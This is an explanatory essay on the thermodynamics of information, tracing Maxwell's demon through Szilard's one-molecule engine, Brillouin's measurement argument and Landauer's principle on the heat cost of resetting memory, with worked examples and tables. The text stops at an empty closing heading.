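# What the Second Law and Landauer's Principle Say About Learning From Measurement

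## What do entropy, information and measurement mean here?

The thermodynamics of information studies the energy and entropy changes required for a physical system to gain, use and discard information. To learn about the world, a physical agent has to correlate its memory with something outside it, and the second law of thermodynamics limits how it can do so. The subject began with a thought experiment that the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell described in a letter to his friend Peter Guthrie Tait in December 1867. Two vessels of gas, one hot and one cold, are separated by a wall with a small hole. A "finite being" watches the molecules and opens or closes the hole with a weightless slide. As Parrondo recounts in *Thermodynamics of Information* (2023), the being lets a molecule out of the hot vessel only if it is slower than the average in the cold one, and out of the cold vessel only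 if it is faster than the average in the hot one. The number of molecules on each side stays the same, but the hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas gets colder without anyone doing work.

Under the second law this should not happen. Heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless some other change goes with it, and no machine working in a cycle can turn the heat of a single body at one temperature into work. A being that could sort molecules would break both rules, since an engine could run on the temperature difference the being made. In *Limitation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a section of *Theory of Heat* (1871), Maxwell concluded that the law is true "as long as we can deal with bodies only in mass". He wrote in a letter to Tait that people cannot do the sorting, "not being clever enough". Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon, and the word now covers any device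 or being that measures molecules and acts on the results to lower a system's entropy.

A simpler demon could let molecules through in only one direction, building up a pressure difference. Parrondo points out that a one-way valve can't replace this demon, because the valve's own thermal motion opens it at random and lets molecules back through. Unlike the valve, the demon has information about the next molecule. The puzzle is whether the demon can use that information to turn heat into work and, if so, what other change compensates for it.

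### Microstates and phase space

A microstate is the complete physical state of a system, down to every particle. Specifying it takes six numbers for a single molecule, three for position and three for momentum, and 6N for N molecules. Physicists treat each microstate as a point in a 6N-dimensional space called phase space. Someone who knows only the temperature and volume of a gas knows which region contains the gas's microstate, but not which point it is. The size of that region is the phase-space volume. Learning that a molecule is in the left half of its box cuts the phase-space volume in half.

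As an isolated classical system evolves, the region of possible microstates moves and changes shape, but its volume stays the same. This is Liouville's theorem. Take a particle of mass 1 coasting along a line, with a position between 0 and 1 and a momentum between 1 and 2. On a graph of momentum against position, the possible microstates fill a square of area 1. Ten units of time later, the position lies anywhere from 10 to 21. The square has sheared into a long thin parallelogram, because the particle travels farther if its momentum is higher, but the area is still 1. An observer who writes down only the range of positions and the range of momenta will draw a rectangle of area 11 around the parallelogram. The rectangle is larger because it leaves out the correlation between position and momentum. Much of what people call the growth of entropy is a loss of this kind of information.

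### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a system's possible states. Claude Shannon, in *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), asked what a measure of uncertainty ought to look like and set three conditions. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. And if someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should equal that of the first choice plus the average uncertainty of the second. Only one formula meets all three, up to a choice of unit:

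H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible states, each with probability p. Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a system with four equally likely states has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats (1 bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats). Multiplying the number of nats by Boltzmann's constant k, which converts temperature into energy, gives the entropy in thermodynamic units, so one bit corresponds to k ln 2. Shannon noted that the formula was already familiar from statistical mechanics, where p is the probability that a system is in a given cell of its phase space.

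Mutual information, written I, is how much knowing one system's state reduces uncertainty about another's. Suppose a molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a box, and a gauge shows the correct half nine times in ten. Before anyone looks at the gauge the uncertainty about the molecule is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.47 bits, so the gauge carries 0.53 bits of mutual information about the molecule. The quantity is symmetric: the molecule's position gives exactly as much information about the gauge. It is zero when the two are statistically independent and positive otherwise. It also links the entropy of a pair of systems to the entropies of its members:

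H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y)

### A system of thirty-two states

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a toy model to show how these quantities constrain each other. Yudkowsky goes on to argue that nobody can form accurate beliefs about a thing without observing it. In the model, system X has eight possible states and system Y has four, so the pair has 32. A law of motion determines which state follows each of the 32. The counterpart of Liouville's theorem is that this law must be one-to-one, so two different starting states never lead to the same end state.

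Suppose that X is certainly in state 1, while Y is equally likely to be in any of its four states. Writing X's state first, let the law of motion include these four steps:

(1,1) → (2,1)
(1,2) → (4,1)
(1,3) → (6,1)
(1,4) → (8,1)

Y started with 2 bits of entropy and finishes with none, since it ends in state 1 wherever it began. X started with none and finishes with 2 bits, because it is equally likely to be in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. A refrigerator similarly cools its contents by warming the kitchen. No one-to-one law could remove Y's entropy and leave X in state 2, because it would have to take (2,1), (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4) all to (2,1). Nor could one lower Y's entropy if X were equally likely to be in any of its eight states and Y, independently, in any of its four. All 32 joint states would then be equally likely, and a one-to-one law can only shuffle them.

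In general, a one-to-one law only moves probabilities from one label to another, so it cannot change the joint entropy H(X,Y). If X and Y start out uncorrelated, their separate entropies add up to H(X,Y) at the start and to at least H(X,Y) at the end. So neither system can lose entropy unless the other gains at least as much, which is the form of the second law that matters for learning.

The "at least" needs explaining because nothing in the model creates entropy. Part of the reason is that if the interaction leaves X and Y correlated, their separate entropies add up to more than the joint entropy, by exactly the mutual information between them. A coarse description adds more. Someone who records only that X has left state 1 will calculate its entropy as log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and conclude that the total has risen by 0.8 bits. Real thermodynamics is similar. Parrondo cautions against equating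 Shannon entropy with thermodynamic entropy, because the Shannon entropy of an isolated system never changes, while thermodynamic entropy rises in any irreversible process. For a system in contact with a heat bath (surroundings large enough to stay at one temperature while exchanging heat), the two agree once the observer discards the correlations between system and bath and every detail of the bath except its average energy. The entropy that a process produces is the sum of the information lost in these two ways.

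### Free energy, and the size of one bit

Heat comes in through the bath. If a quantity of heat Q flows out of a bath at temperature T, the bath's entropy falls by Q/T, so the system's entropy must rise by at least that much: ΔS ≥ Q/T. The system's energy changes by the heat it takes in plus the work W that someone does on it, so ΔE = Q + W. Eliminating Q leaves

W ≥ ΔE − TΔS

The right-hand side is the change in the free energy, F = E − TS, which *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) describes as the energy "free" to be converted to work. Raising a system's free energy by some amount takes at least that much work, and lowering it by the same amount yields at most that much. Over a complete cycle the free energy returns to its starting value, so a cycle that uses only one bath can't produce net work.

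Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, showed that the same bound holds for states far from equilibrium, and gave a simple example. A gas of N molecules sits in the left half of a box, behind a wall, and someone removes the wall. At that instant the gas has the same energy as a gas spread through the whole box, but its entropy is lower by Nk ln 2, so its free energy is higher by NkT ln 2. If the gas simply spreads out, all of this extra free energy is lost. If someone puts the wall back at once and lets the gas push it slowly across the box as a piston, the gas does NkT ln 2 of work and draws the energy from the bath as heat. For a mole of gas at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is about 1,730 joules.

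For a single molecule, as in the imaginary engine that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1929, one bit corresponds to kT ln 2 of energy, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. This is a little under half the average kinetic energy of a gas molecule at that temperature. Nearly every argument about how much energy learning requires depends on this relation. At this rate, the eight billion bits in a gigabyte correspond to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, which a one-watt lamp uses in 23 trillionths of a second.

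At this scale, results vary by chance, and the second law holds only on average. The chance of finding every molecule of a gas in the left half of its box is one in two for a single molecule, about one in a thousand for ten, and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred. If someone pushes a piston into the right half of a one-molecule box without checking where the molecule is, the piston will sometimes meet no resistance and compress the gas without any work. On other tries the piston hits the molecule, and over many tries the work spent on those collisions at least cancels the gains. The bound W ≥ ΔF applies to the average work over all the tries. A demon checks where the molecule is first, and pushes only when the right half is empty.

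### Measurement as correlation

The proof that neither system can lose entropy without a compensating increase in the other assumed that the two start out uncorrelated. After a measurement, that assumption no longer holds, because measurement is an interaction that makes the state of a memory depend on the state of the thing measured. This doesn't require a mind. A thermometer in a pan of water is measuring whether or not anyone reads it. Parrondo's ideal measurement starts with the system and apparatus uncorrelated, leaves the system unchanged, and involves no contact between the two before or after. The memory is also a physical object. Lutz and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information*, trace that point to the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued that information must obey the laws of thermodynamics because it is stored in physical objects such as books and memory sticks.

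Give the demon a memory M with four states and start it in state 1, which will serve as blank. Y is again equally likely to be in any of its four states. The measurement copies Y's state into M, so that (1,1) stays put, (1,2) becomes (2,2), (1,3) becomes (3,3) and (1,4) becomes (4,4), with M written first. Then the demon uses the record. Knowing where Y is, it applies whichever push will bring Y to state 1, so that (2,2) becomes (2,1), (3,3) becomes (3,1) and (4,4) becomes (4,1). Both steps are one-to-one. In bits, the accounts look like this:

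| Stage | H(M) | H(Y) | I(M;Y) | H(M,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| With the record in memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the demon has used it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The middle row matters most. Two unrelated systems with 2 bits each would have a joint entropy of 4 bits. With a perfect two-bit record, the joint entropy is only 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits, because anyone who knows M's state also knows Y's. The demon then uses up that correlation to reduce Y's entropy while M's stays the same. This step looks like cooling with no entropy increase elsewhere, because M's entropy had already increased while it was taking the record, when it went from one possible state to four. Maxwell's description left out the demon's memory, which is where the entropy went.

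In that middle row, Y still has 2 bits of entropy for an observer without the record, but zero for anyone with access to it. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, regards this dependence on the observer as the source of the problem. If the probabilities describe only an ordinary observer's ignorance, a better-informed observer could always get round the second law. Kastner proposes to solve this with quantum theory, in which the uncertainty belongs to the molecules themselves. Kastner also argues that measurement itself saves the second law from the demon, as Szilard and later the physicist Léon Brillouin had proposed, and gives the uncertainty principle as the reason. The toy model leaves out any such effect because its measurement does not disturb Y.

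The scheme also depends on M being blank at the start. Suppose instead that M is equally likely to be in any of its four states, independently of Y. The pair then has 4 bits of entropy, the most that two four-state systems can have, and every one-to-one law leaves it with 4. At that maximum, M and Y can have no mutual information, so no interaction between them can produce a record. Once the demon has used its record, its memory is in this same condition, with 2 bits of entropy and no correlation with Y. Before measuring again, the demon must find another blank memory or blank the old one, and under Landauer's principle blanking it moves those 2 bits of entropy somewhere else.

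## Why did measurement itself first seem to cost entropy?

For about thirty years after 1929, the leading answer to Maxwell's puzzle was that the demon produces entropy when it makes a measurement. The idea that it does so when it clears its memory came later. Physicists had good reason to expect a hidden source of entropy somewhere, because earlier designs for a demon made of ordinary parts had all failed under theoretical analysis.

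### Smoluchowski's trapdoor

Pollen grains seen jittering in water under a microscope are turning heat into motion, with no colder body to take up any of the heat. Earman and Norton (1998), in *Exorcist XIV*, quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré saying in 1904 that this is contrary to the second law. Nobody gets useful work out of a jittering grain, but it was unclear whether some mechanism could accumulate the favourable jitters. The Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski examined several candidates in 1912 and 1914. The best known is the one-way valve, a hole in a wall with a flap that should let molecules through in only one direction. It fails because the flap's own thermal motion lets them back.

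Better engineering would not help. The spring that holds the flap shut must be so weak that a single molecule can push the flap open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* explains that collisions feed energy into the spring until it is as hot as the gas. A stiffer spring would keep the flap still, but then the molecules couldn't open it.

Smoluchowski therefore proposed a weaker second law: no automatic device can go on producing work indefinitely from the heat of the coldest body around. The restriction to automatic devices left open whether an intelligent being could do so. In one of Smoluchowski's machines, a small body B shuttles between two larger ones, A and C, all starting at the same temperature. If B leaves A only when a fluctuation has made B slightly hot, and leaves C only when a fluctuation has made it slightly cold, heat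 moves from A to C. Smoluchowski thought that no mechanism could time the departures, because its own fluctuations are independent of B's. A being that knew B's temperature exactly could time them. Smoluchowski doubted that a real animal would achieve a net gain, since nerves and muscles use up energy, but did not rule it out. After the 1912 lecture, a listener named Kaufmann suggested that an intelligent being's success with such a machine might show that the laws of physics and chemistry do not fully explain life.

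### One molecule in a cylinder

Szilard (1929), in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, set out to close this gap without any theory of nerves and muscles. The machine is a closed cylinder in contact with a heat bath at temperature T, with a single molecule inside. One cycle goes like this:

1. The operator slides a thin partition into the middle of the cylinder, which traps the molecule in one half.
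2. The operator finds out which half.
3. The operator connects a weight to the partition so that the weight will rise as the partition moves towards the empty half.
4. The molecule hits the partition again and again and drives it slowly, like a piston, to the end of the cylinder.
5. The operator takes the partition out, and the molecule has the whole cylinder to itself again.

The work follows from the ideal gas law. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. Pushing the piston through a small extra volume dv takes work of (kT/v) dv, and adding this up from half the cylinder, V/2, to the whole of it, V, gives

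W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2

To get this much, the operator has to gear the weight so that its force nearly matches the average pressure at every position of the piston. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all the energy for the work comes from the bath as heat. The bath's entropy falls by k ln 2, while the gas returns to its initial state. At 300 kelvin, raising a one-gram weight by a millimetre would take about 3.4 million billion cycles, but nothing in the description limits the number of cycles.

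Without step 2 the machine is useless, because an operator who guesses will connect the weight the wrong way half the time. Szilard compared any blind attempt to exploit fluctuations to a game of chance, in which a player sometimes wins but can't expect to profit.

Jauch and Baron objected in 1972 that step 1 is already illegitimate because it halves the gas's volume without work, contrary to the gas laws. Earman and Norton reply that those laws describe average pressures and densities. A one-molecule gas constantly undergoes large fluctuations, and the engine is meant to test whether someone can exploit such fluctuations systematically.

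### A lever that stays put

Szilard then simplified the operator's task. A mechanism can move the piston, so the operator only has to push a lever to the right if the molecule is in the upper half of the upright cylinder and to the left if it is in the lower half. The operator's intelligence only links the molecule's height x to the lever's position y. Szilard generalised this link into a definition of measurement, in which a quantity y measures a fluctuating quantity x if the value of y depends on the value of x at a given moment and y then keeps its value for some time while x goes on changing.

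The lever must also keep showing where the molecule was after the molecule moves. Suppose the molecule starts in the upper half, the lever is to the right and the piston is moving down. The molecule soon crosses the midpoint. If the lever still followed it, the lever would flip to the left and the mechanism would drive the piston back up, using the work it had just gained to compress the gas. Szilard called the ability to retain the earlier position "a sort of memory faculty", and argued that such a memory would be enough to break the second law if measurement produced no entropy.

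### A price for each outcome

How much entropy would a measurement have to produce to make up for the gain? Szilard let the partition go in at any height, so that the two outcomes have probabilities w₁ and w₂, and allowed each outcome its own average cost in entropy, S₁ or S₂. The condition is

exp(−S₁/k) + exp(−S₂/k) ≤ 1

When the molecule is trapped in a fraction w of the volume, the gas expands by a factor of 1/w and lowers the bath's entropy by k ln(1/w). Averaged over both outcomes, the bath loses −k(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂), the same formula Shannon published nearly twenty years later. The average entropy produced by measurement, w₁S₁ + w₂S₂, must be at least as large. Szilard assumed that S₁ and S₂ depend on the measuring device and not on how often each outcome occurs, so this condition has to hold wherever the operator puts the partition. The entropy produced minus the entropy lost is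 smallest when w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio of exp(−S₁/k) to exp(−S₂/k), where it equals −k ln[exp(−S₁/k) + exp(−S₂/k)]. This is zero or more exactly when the sum in brackets is 1 or less.

A device with S₁ = S₂ = k ln 2 just meets the condition, since each term is then ½. One outcome can produce very little entropy if the other produces enough. For example, a device with S₁ = 0.105k and S₂ = 2.303k also just meets the condition, since its terms are 0.9 and 0.1.

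Now put the partition where it leaves 90 per cent of the volume on one side. Nine times in ten the molecule is in the large part, and the expansion yields only kT ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 kT. One time in ten it is in the small part and the expansion yields kT ln 10, or 2.303 kT. The mean gain is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 kT, less than half of what an even partition gives. Whether the cost merely covers this gain or exceeds it depends on the device:

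| Partition | Mean entropy taken from the bath | Mean cost if S₁ = S₂ = 0.693k | Mean cost if S₁ = 0.105k, S₂ = 2.303k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.693k | 0.693k | 1.204k |
| 90:10 | 0.325k | 0.693k | 0.325k |

A device breaks even only on a partition whose probabilities match those built into the device. For other partitions, Ray and Crutchfield (2020), in *Variations on a Demonic Theme*, identify the excess as the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how badly one set fits the other.

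All of these figures are averages. With the 90:10 partition and the device that produces equal entropy for both outcomes, one cycle in ten removes 2.303k of entropy from the bath while the measurement produces only 0.693k. Szilard's condition allows such cycles, but it prevents a net reduction in entropy on average.

### Assuming the law

Szilard openly assumed the second law to derive this condition, so his argument does not show that measurements actually produce the entropy. His general proof uses a gas of molecules of two kinds that slowly turn into each other. An operator tags each molecule y = 1 or y = −1 according to its current kind, then separates the two kinds into two containers, without any work, using membranes that let only one kind through. In each container the molecules gradually return to the usual mixture of kinds, and if the operator carries out this step reversibly, the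 heat bath loses entropy. The operator then swaps in membranes that respond to the tags and slides the containers back together, again without work. The gas is back in its original state but the bath has lost entropy, so Szilard concluded that the tagging must have produced at least as much entropy, unless the second law fails.

Kastner calls this argument circular. It is circular as a defence of the second law against the demon, but it is valid as a deduction from the law. If the law applies to the gas, the bath and the being together, the missing entropy has to appear somewhere in the cycle. Szilard's argument is weaker in assigning that entropy to measurement, because the tags also have to return to their original distribution, and he assumed that this produces no entropy. Ray and Crutchfield find that the tags' initial distribution determines how much entropy comes from writing them and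 how much from restoring them. Szilard allowed any initial mixture of tags. Unless they all start out alike, the being overwrites old tags when it writes new ones, so measuring and erasing happen in a single step.

### Which step of the device produces the entropy?

To see the entropy appear, Szilard also designed an inanimate device that measures. It uses the energy of a small body K to record the position of a slowly swinging pointer. The pointer holds K against a heat-conducting piece A while it is in one range of positions, and against a similar piece B otherwise. At the start everything is at temperature T₀. To measure, a machine slowly cools A to T_A and heats B to T_B, taking each through a series of baths at closely spaced temperatures. K cools or heats along with the piece it is touching. The machine then cuts off the baths. The pointer swings on, but K keeps its energy, which still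 shows where the pointer was. Finally, the machine connects A and B to the bath at T₀ again, which returns K to its starting condition.

The slow cooling and heating produce no entropy, because K is always at almost the same temperature as the bath it exchanges heat with, so any entropy one loses, the other gains. Storing the record produces none either. The entropy comes from the last step, when heat flows across the gap between K's temperature and T₀. Running through the series of baths in reverse would avoid the gap. But a cold K would need the baths between T_A and T₀, a hot K would need those between T₀ and T_B, and the machine follows the same schedule whatever the result. Szilard wrote that the increase "cannot possibly be avoided", because after the measurement we do not know which series to use.

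Szilard calculated the entropy produced for a K with two energy levels, in the limit where a cold K is certain to be in the lower level and a hot K in the upper. If p and q are the probabilities of finding K in the lower and upper levels at T₀, K produces entropy of −k ln p as it relaxes from a cold record and −k ln q from a hot one. The rarer the recorded state is at T₀, the more entropy K produces. Since p + q = 1, the device satisfies Szilard's condition with equality. The last column of the table shows this device with p = 0.9.

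So in Szilard's own example, the entropy increases when the memory returns to its standard state, the same step to which Landauer attributed the increase in 1961. Szilard still attributed it to the measurement. He didn't need to separate the stages, because the second law constrains only the whole cycle. Kastner writes that Szilard offered no specific physical explanation of the entropy increase, which seems to overlook K. But K is only one device, and its agreement with the bound can't show that every other device must obey it.

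### Brillouin's torch

In 1951, Léon Brillouin published an argument that made vivid the idea that measurement increases entropy. His demon stands at Maxwell's trapdoor and has to see molecules approaching. The gas, the walls and the demon are all at temperature T, so thermal radiation fills the space between them, and a molecule doesn't stand out against it. The demon therefore needs a torch with a filament hotter than the gas. Light from the torch bounces off a molecule into a detector.

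The detector can distinguish a reflected photon from a thermal one only if thermal photons of that frequency are rare, so the photon's energy hν (its frequency ν times Planck's constant h) must be well above kT. By Planck's radiation law, a single mode of the radiation field holds on average 0.58 thermal photons if hν equals kT, but only 0.000045 if hν is ten times kT. When the detector absorbs the reflected photon, the energy turns into heat and the entropy rises by hν/T, which is more than k. With green light at 300 kelvin, the rise is about 90k per photon. Knowing which half of a cylinder contains a molecule lets the demon reduce entropy by at most k ln 2, or 0.69k, so total entropy still increases. In Brillouin's own accounts the reduction is even smaller, because sorting one molecule rules out only a tiny fraction of the microstates of the whole gas.

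Kastner notes that, even for a torch, much depends on how far the photon's energy must exceed kT. The larger difficulty is that the argument covers only measurements made with a torch. These produce entropy because the photon must stand out against thermal noise and the detector then absorbs it. Norton has since argued that thermal noise is the real source of entropy production of this kind. Szilard's definition of measurement doesn't involve photons, and requires only that y come to depend on x and then keep its value. The torch argument also doesn't give a fixed amount of entropy per bit, since a photon produces hν/T whether the two possible answers are equally likely or have probabilities of 90% and 10%.

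In the second part of *Exorcist XIV* (1999), Earman and Norton describe Brillouin's demonstrations as suggestive examples from which readers generalised. Other physicists proposed detectors that need no light. In 1971, Chambadal imagined two rods touching the partition in Szilard's engine, so that the partition's first movement would reveal which side the molecule was on. Jauch and Baron replaced the rods with electrical contacts. Earman and Norton find the designs too sketchy to tell whether thermal jostling would stop them from working.

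Even for measurements made with light, the argument was less settled than it seemed. In 1951 the physicist Dennis Gabor described a device that circulates light of nearly one colour through one end of a long chamber until a molecule scatters some of it into a sensor. He calculated that the device would produce less entropy than the engine removes if light behaved classically, and that the scheme fails only because light is quantised. Brillouin later analysed the same device and concluded that it must fail, apparently without relying on any difference between classical and quantum light, which contradicts Gabor's result for the classical case.

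### From one torch to a price per bit

In *The Negentropy Principle of Information*, Brillouin (1953) turned the example into a principle by comparing the statistical definition of information with Boltzmann's formula for entropy. If an observation cuts the number of equally likely microstates from W₀ to W₁, the information gained is k ln(W₀/W₁), which equals the fall in the system's entropy. Information therefore enters the total entropy with a minus sign, S = S₀ − I, and Brillouin called negative entropy "negentropy". The principle is that an experimenter who gains information ΔI must raise the entropy of the system and the laboratory by some ΔS₀ at least as large, and never by less than k ln 2 per observation. The ratio ΔI/ΔS₀ is the efficiency of the experiment. Using a green photon to find which half of a cylinder a molecule is in has an efficiency of less than 1 per cent.

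Earman and Norton object that this is the second law with one quantity of entropy renamed. If the demon and the gas together obey the law, the demon fails, and nobody needs the concept of information to explain why. If they don't, the principle needs more independent support than a few examples with torches.

Meanwhile, the mathematician John von Neumann had stated Szilard's result in a simpler form. He wrote in 1932 that Szilard had shown k ln 2 to be the "thermodynamic value" of knowing which of two alternatives holds. This left out the trade-off between S₁ and S₂, the restriction to averages, and the fact that Szilard had started from the second law. Brillouin sometimes insisted that the principle holds only on average, but according to Earman and Norton most later accounts dropped the qualification. It can't have helped that Szilard's paper, as Still notes in *To Work is to Think*, did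 not appear in English until 1964.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1961 Brillouin, Gabor and the physicist Jerome Rothstein had built an influential case that measuring each bit requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, and von Neumann had suggested the same minimum for every act of information processing. That year, Landauer presented his argument about resetting a memory as a way to make Brillouin's and von Neumann's claims more precise. He did not reject the energy requirement for measurement outright, as the physicist Charles Bennett would in 1982.

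## Why does resetting a memory give off heat?

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer asked what physical limits engineers would meet as they made circuits smaller and faster. He complained that Brillouin's work on measurement never settled when coupling two systems counts as a measurement, and pointed out that coupling does not in itself dissipate energy. He instead studied the clearing of a memory to find the minimum energy that processing information must dissipate.

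### A particle in a double well

Landauer's memory is a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well represents ZERO and the right well represents ONE. The barrier is so much higher than kT that thermal motion rarely carries the particle over it. Resetting the memory, which Landauer called RESTORE TO ONE, means making sure the particle ends up in the right well, whichever well it started in.

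Anyone who knows where the particle is can reset it to the right well without using up energy. If it is already there, they leave it alone. If it is in the left well, they push it to the top of the barrier and hold it back on the way down, which recovers the energy they put in. But these are two different routines, and a computer generally runs the same routine whatever the data. Landauer showed that without friction, no single push that varies over time in a fixed way can do both, because the laws of mechanics also work backwards in time. In reverse, the same push would have to send a particle at rest in the right well sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, which is impossible because the same starting condition always leads to the same outcome.

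Friction makes the reset easy. A strong push drives the particle to the far right from either well, and friction stops it from bouncing back as the push dies away. Landauer argued that computers need energy losses of this kind to wipe out details of a signal's history that would otherwise build up from step to step.

A slower procedure wastes less. Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, describe it in four steps:

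1. Lower the barrier to less than kT, so that thermal motion carries the particle back and forth between the wells.
2. Slowly tilt the wells, for instance with an electric field if the particle is charged, until the particle is almost certainly on the right.
3. Raise the barrier again.
4. Slowly remove the tilt.

Lowering the barrier takes negligible work. The particle is then like Szilard's molecule when it is free to move through the whole cylinder, and the tilt squeezes it into half the space. Its average energy stays the same but its entropy falls by k ln 2, so its free energy rises by kT ln 2. If the operator works slowly enough, the squeeze takes only kT ln 2 of work, all of which goes into the bath as heat. With N identical wells instead of two, the heat is kT ln N.

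Resetting a random bit, one equally likely to be ZERO or ONE, gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat on average, whatever the procedure. The reset lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. The bath must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, so at temperature T it must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, describes this as entropy moving from the "information bearing" degrees of freedom, the parts of the device that encode data, to the rest of the device or its surroundings. The entropy usually leaves as heat, though Bennett notes that a device could also get rid of it by disordering something nearby.

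The same reasoning covers any logically irreversible operation, meaning one that maps two or more logical states to one, so that nobody can recover the earlier state from the later one. Landauer's example is a machine with three bits, p, q and r. In one cycle it replaces both p and q with r, and replaces r with 1 if p and q were both 1 and with 0 otherwise. Eight equally likely starting states lead to only four final states, two with probability 1/8 and two with probability 3/8. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 1.81, so the machine must give off at least 0.82 kT. (Landauer's paper has 1.18 kT, apparently because he worked in bits and left out the conversion.)

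Practical devices give off far more heat than the minimum. Jordan and Manikandan put it at about a thousand times the minimum for silicon devices, while Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put it at a billion times the minimum for modern computers.

### Random, known and biased bits

Landauer first did the calculation for bits in thermal equilibrium, whose particles wander freely between the wells. In a stored bit, the particle has to stay in one well to preserve the data. To apply his result to stored bits, Landauer treated a long random chain of ZEROs and ONEs as equivalent to a collection of wandering particles, a step the philosopher John Norton has since criticized. Landauer added that computers seldom work on random data, since one value may be more common than the other, or each bit may depend on the one before.

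Suppose someone uses the four-step procedure on three kinds of bit. The bath gains the same entropy each time, but the memory loses different amounts:

| Bit | Entropy the memory loses | Entropy the bath gains | Entropy created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (50:50) | 0.693k | 0.693k | 0 |
| Biased (90:10) | 0.325k | 0.693k | 0.368k |
| Known | 0 | 0.693k | 0.693k |

If the bit is random, lowering the barrier doesn't change the statistics, because the particle was already equally likely to be in either well. The procedure creates no entropy, so it is thermodynamically reversible even though it is logically irreversible. Running the steps backwards would return the kT ln 2 as work, but the memory would end up with a new random bit instead of the old one. Landauer compared a set of reset bits to the aligned spins used in magnetic cooling, which draw heat from their surroundings as they become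 disordered.

With a known bit, lowering the barrier lets the particle spread over twice the space without doing any work. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand freely and then compressing it again. He considers a known bit the usual case in computing, because a computer's starting state determines the data at every later step. The procedure gives off no more heat than for a random bit, but here all of that heat is avoidable, because someone who knows the bit could use the routine that suits it.

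If a biased bit holds one value nine times in ten, its entropy is 0.325k, so resetting it gives off at least 0.325 kT of heat on average. *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound* (Myrvold, 2024) describes a procedure that reaches this minimum, using one molecule in a cylinder with a partition in the middle. Suppose the molecule is on the left nine times in ten, and the left is also the reset state. The operator slowly moves the partition until the left part takes up 90 per cent of the volume, removes the partition, and slowly compresses the gas back into the left half. If the molecule started on the left, it does work on the partition during the first step, and the whole procedure gives off only 0.105 kT. If it started on the right, the operator has to compress it into the last tenth of the cylinder during that step, and the total is 2.303 kT. The mean is 0.325 kT, the same as the mean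 work from Szilard's engine with a 90:10 partition.

### The cost of assuming the wrong odds

Myrvold's procedure is only the best one if the odds really are 90:10. Suppose that a reset procedure creates no entropy when the two values have probabilities q₀ and q₁. It must then give off an average of −kT ln q₀ when it resets a ZERO and −kT ln q₁ when it resets a ONE. If the actual probabilities are p₀ and p₁, the mean heat is

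−kT Σ p ln q = kT [−Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)]

The first sum in the brackets, with its minus sign, is the bit's Shannon entropy, which sets the minimum. The other is the relative entropy between the actual and the assumed odds, which Ray and Crutchfield also found in Szilard's measuring devices. For a 90:10 bit and a 50:50 procedure the two are 0.325 and 0.368, which add up to 0.693. Here is the mean heat, in units of kT, for some other combinations:

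| Odds assumed (ONE:ZERO) | Actual odds 50:50 | Actual odds 90:10 | Actual odds 10:90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90:10 | 1.204 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
| 99:1 | 2.308 | 0.470 | 4.146 |

An agent whose memory usually holds ONE can reset it with less heat if it assumes ONE is more common, even if it exaggerates the odds somewhat. If it is wrong about which value is more common, it gives off more heat than if it had assumed nothing, and the extra heat grows without limit as the assumed odds become more extreme.

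Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2016), in *Dependence of dissipation on the initial distribution over states*, proved a more general result. Any fixed process in contact with a bath at one temperature has starting odds for which it dissipates least. With any other starting odds, the extra dissipation is kT times the fall in relative entropy between the actual and best distributions over the course of the process. This is exact as long as the best odds give every state some probability, and no other detail of the process matters. A reset leaves the memory in the same final state whatever the starting odds, so the relative entropy falls to zero and the extra heat is kT times its initial value. An operation that only swaps ZERO and ONE leaves the relative entropy unchanged, so wrong odds add no dissipation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert called the extra dissipation "incorrect prior dissipation". It is now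 usually called mismatch cost, as in *Dependence of integrated, instantaneous, and fluctuating entropy production on the initial state* (2021), which extends the result to quantum systems.

Sometimes a designer can't know the odds, such as when several people will use the same computer. The best single reset procedure is then the one designed for the average of the possible odds, according to *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of uncertain stochastic processes* (2022). If half the users store ONE nine times in ten and the other half store ZERO nine times in ten, the average is 50:50. Each reset gives off 0.693 kT of heat, while a procedure tailored to each user would give off only 0.325 kT.

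### Static and dynamic probabilities

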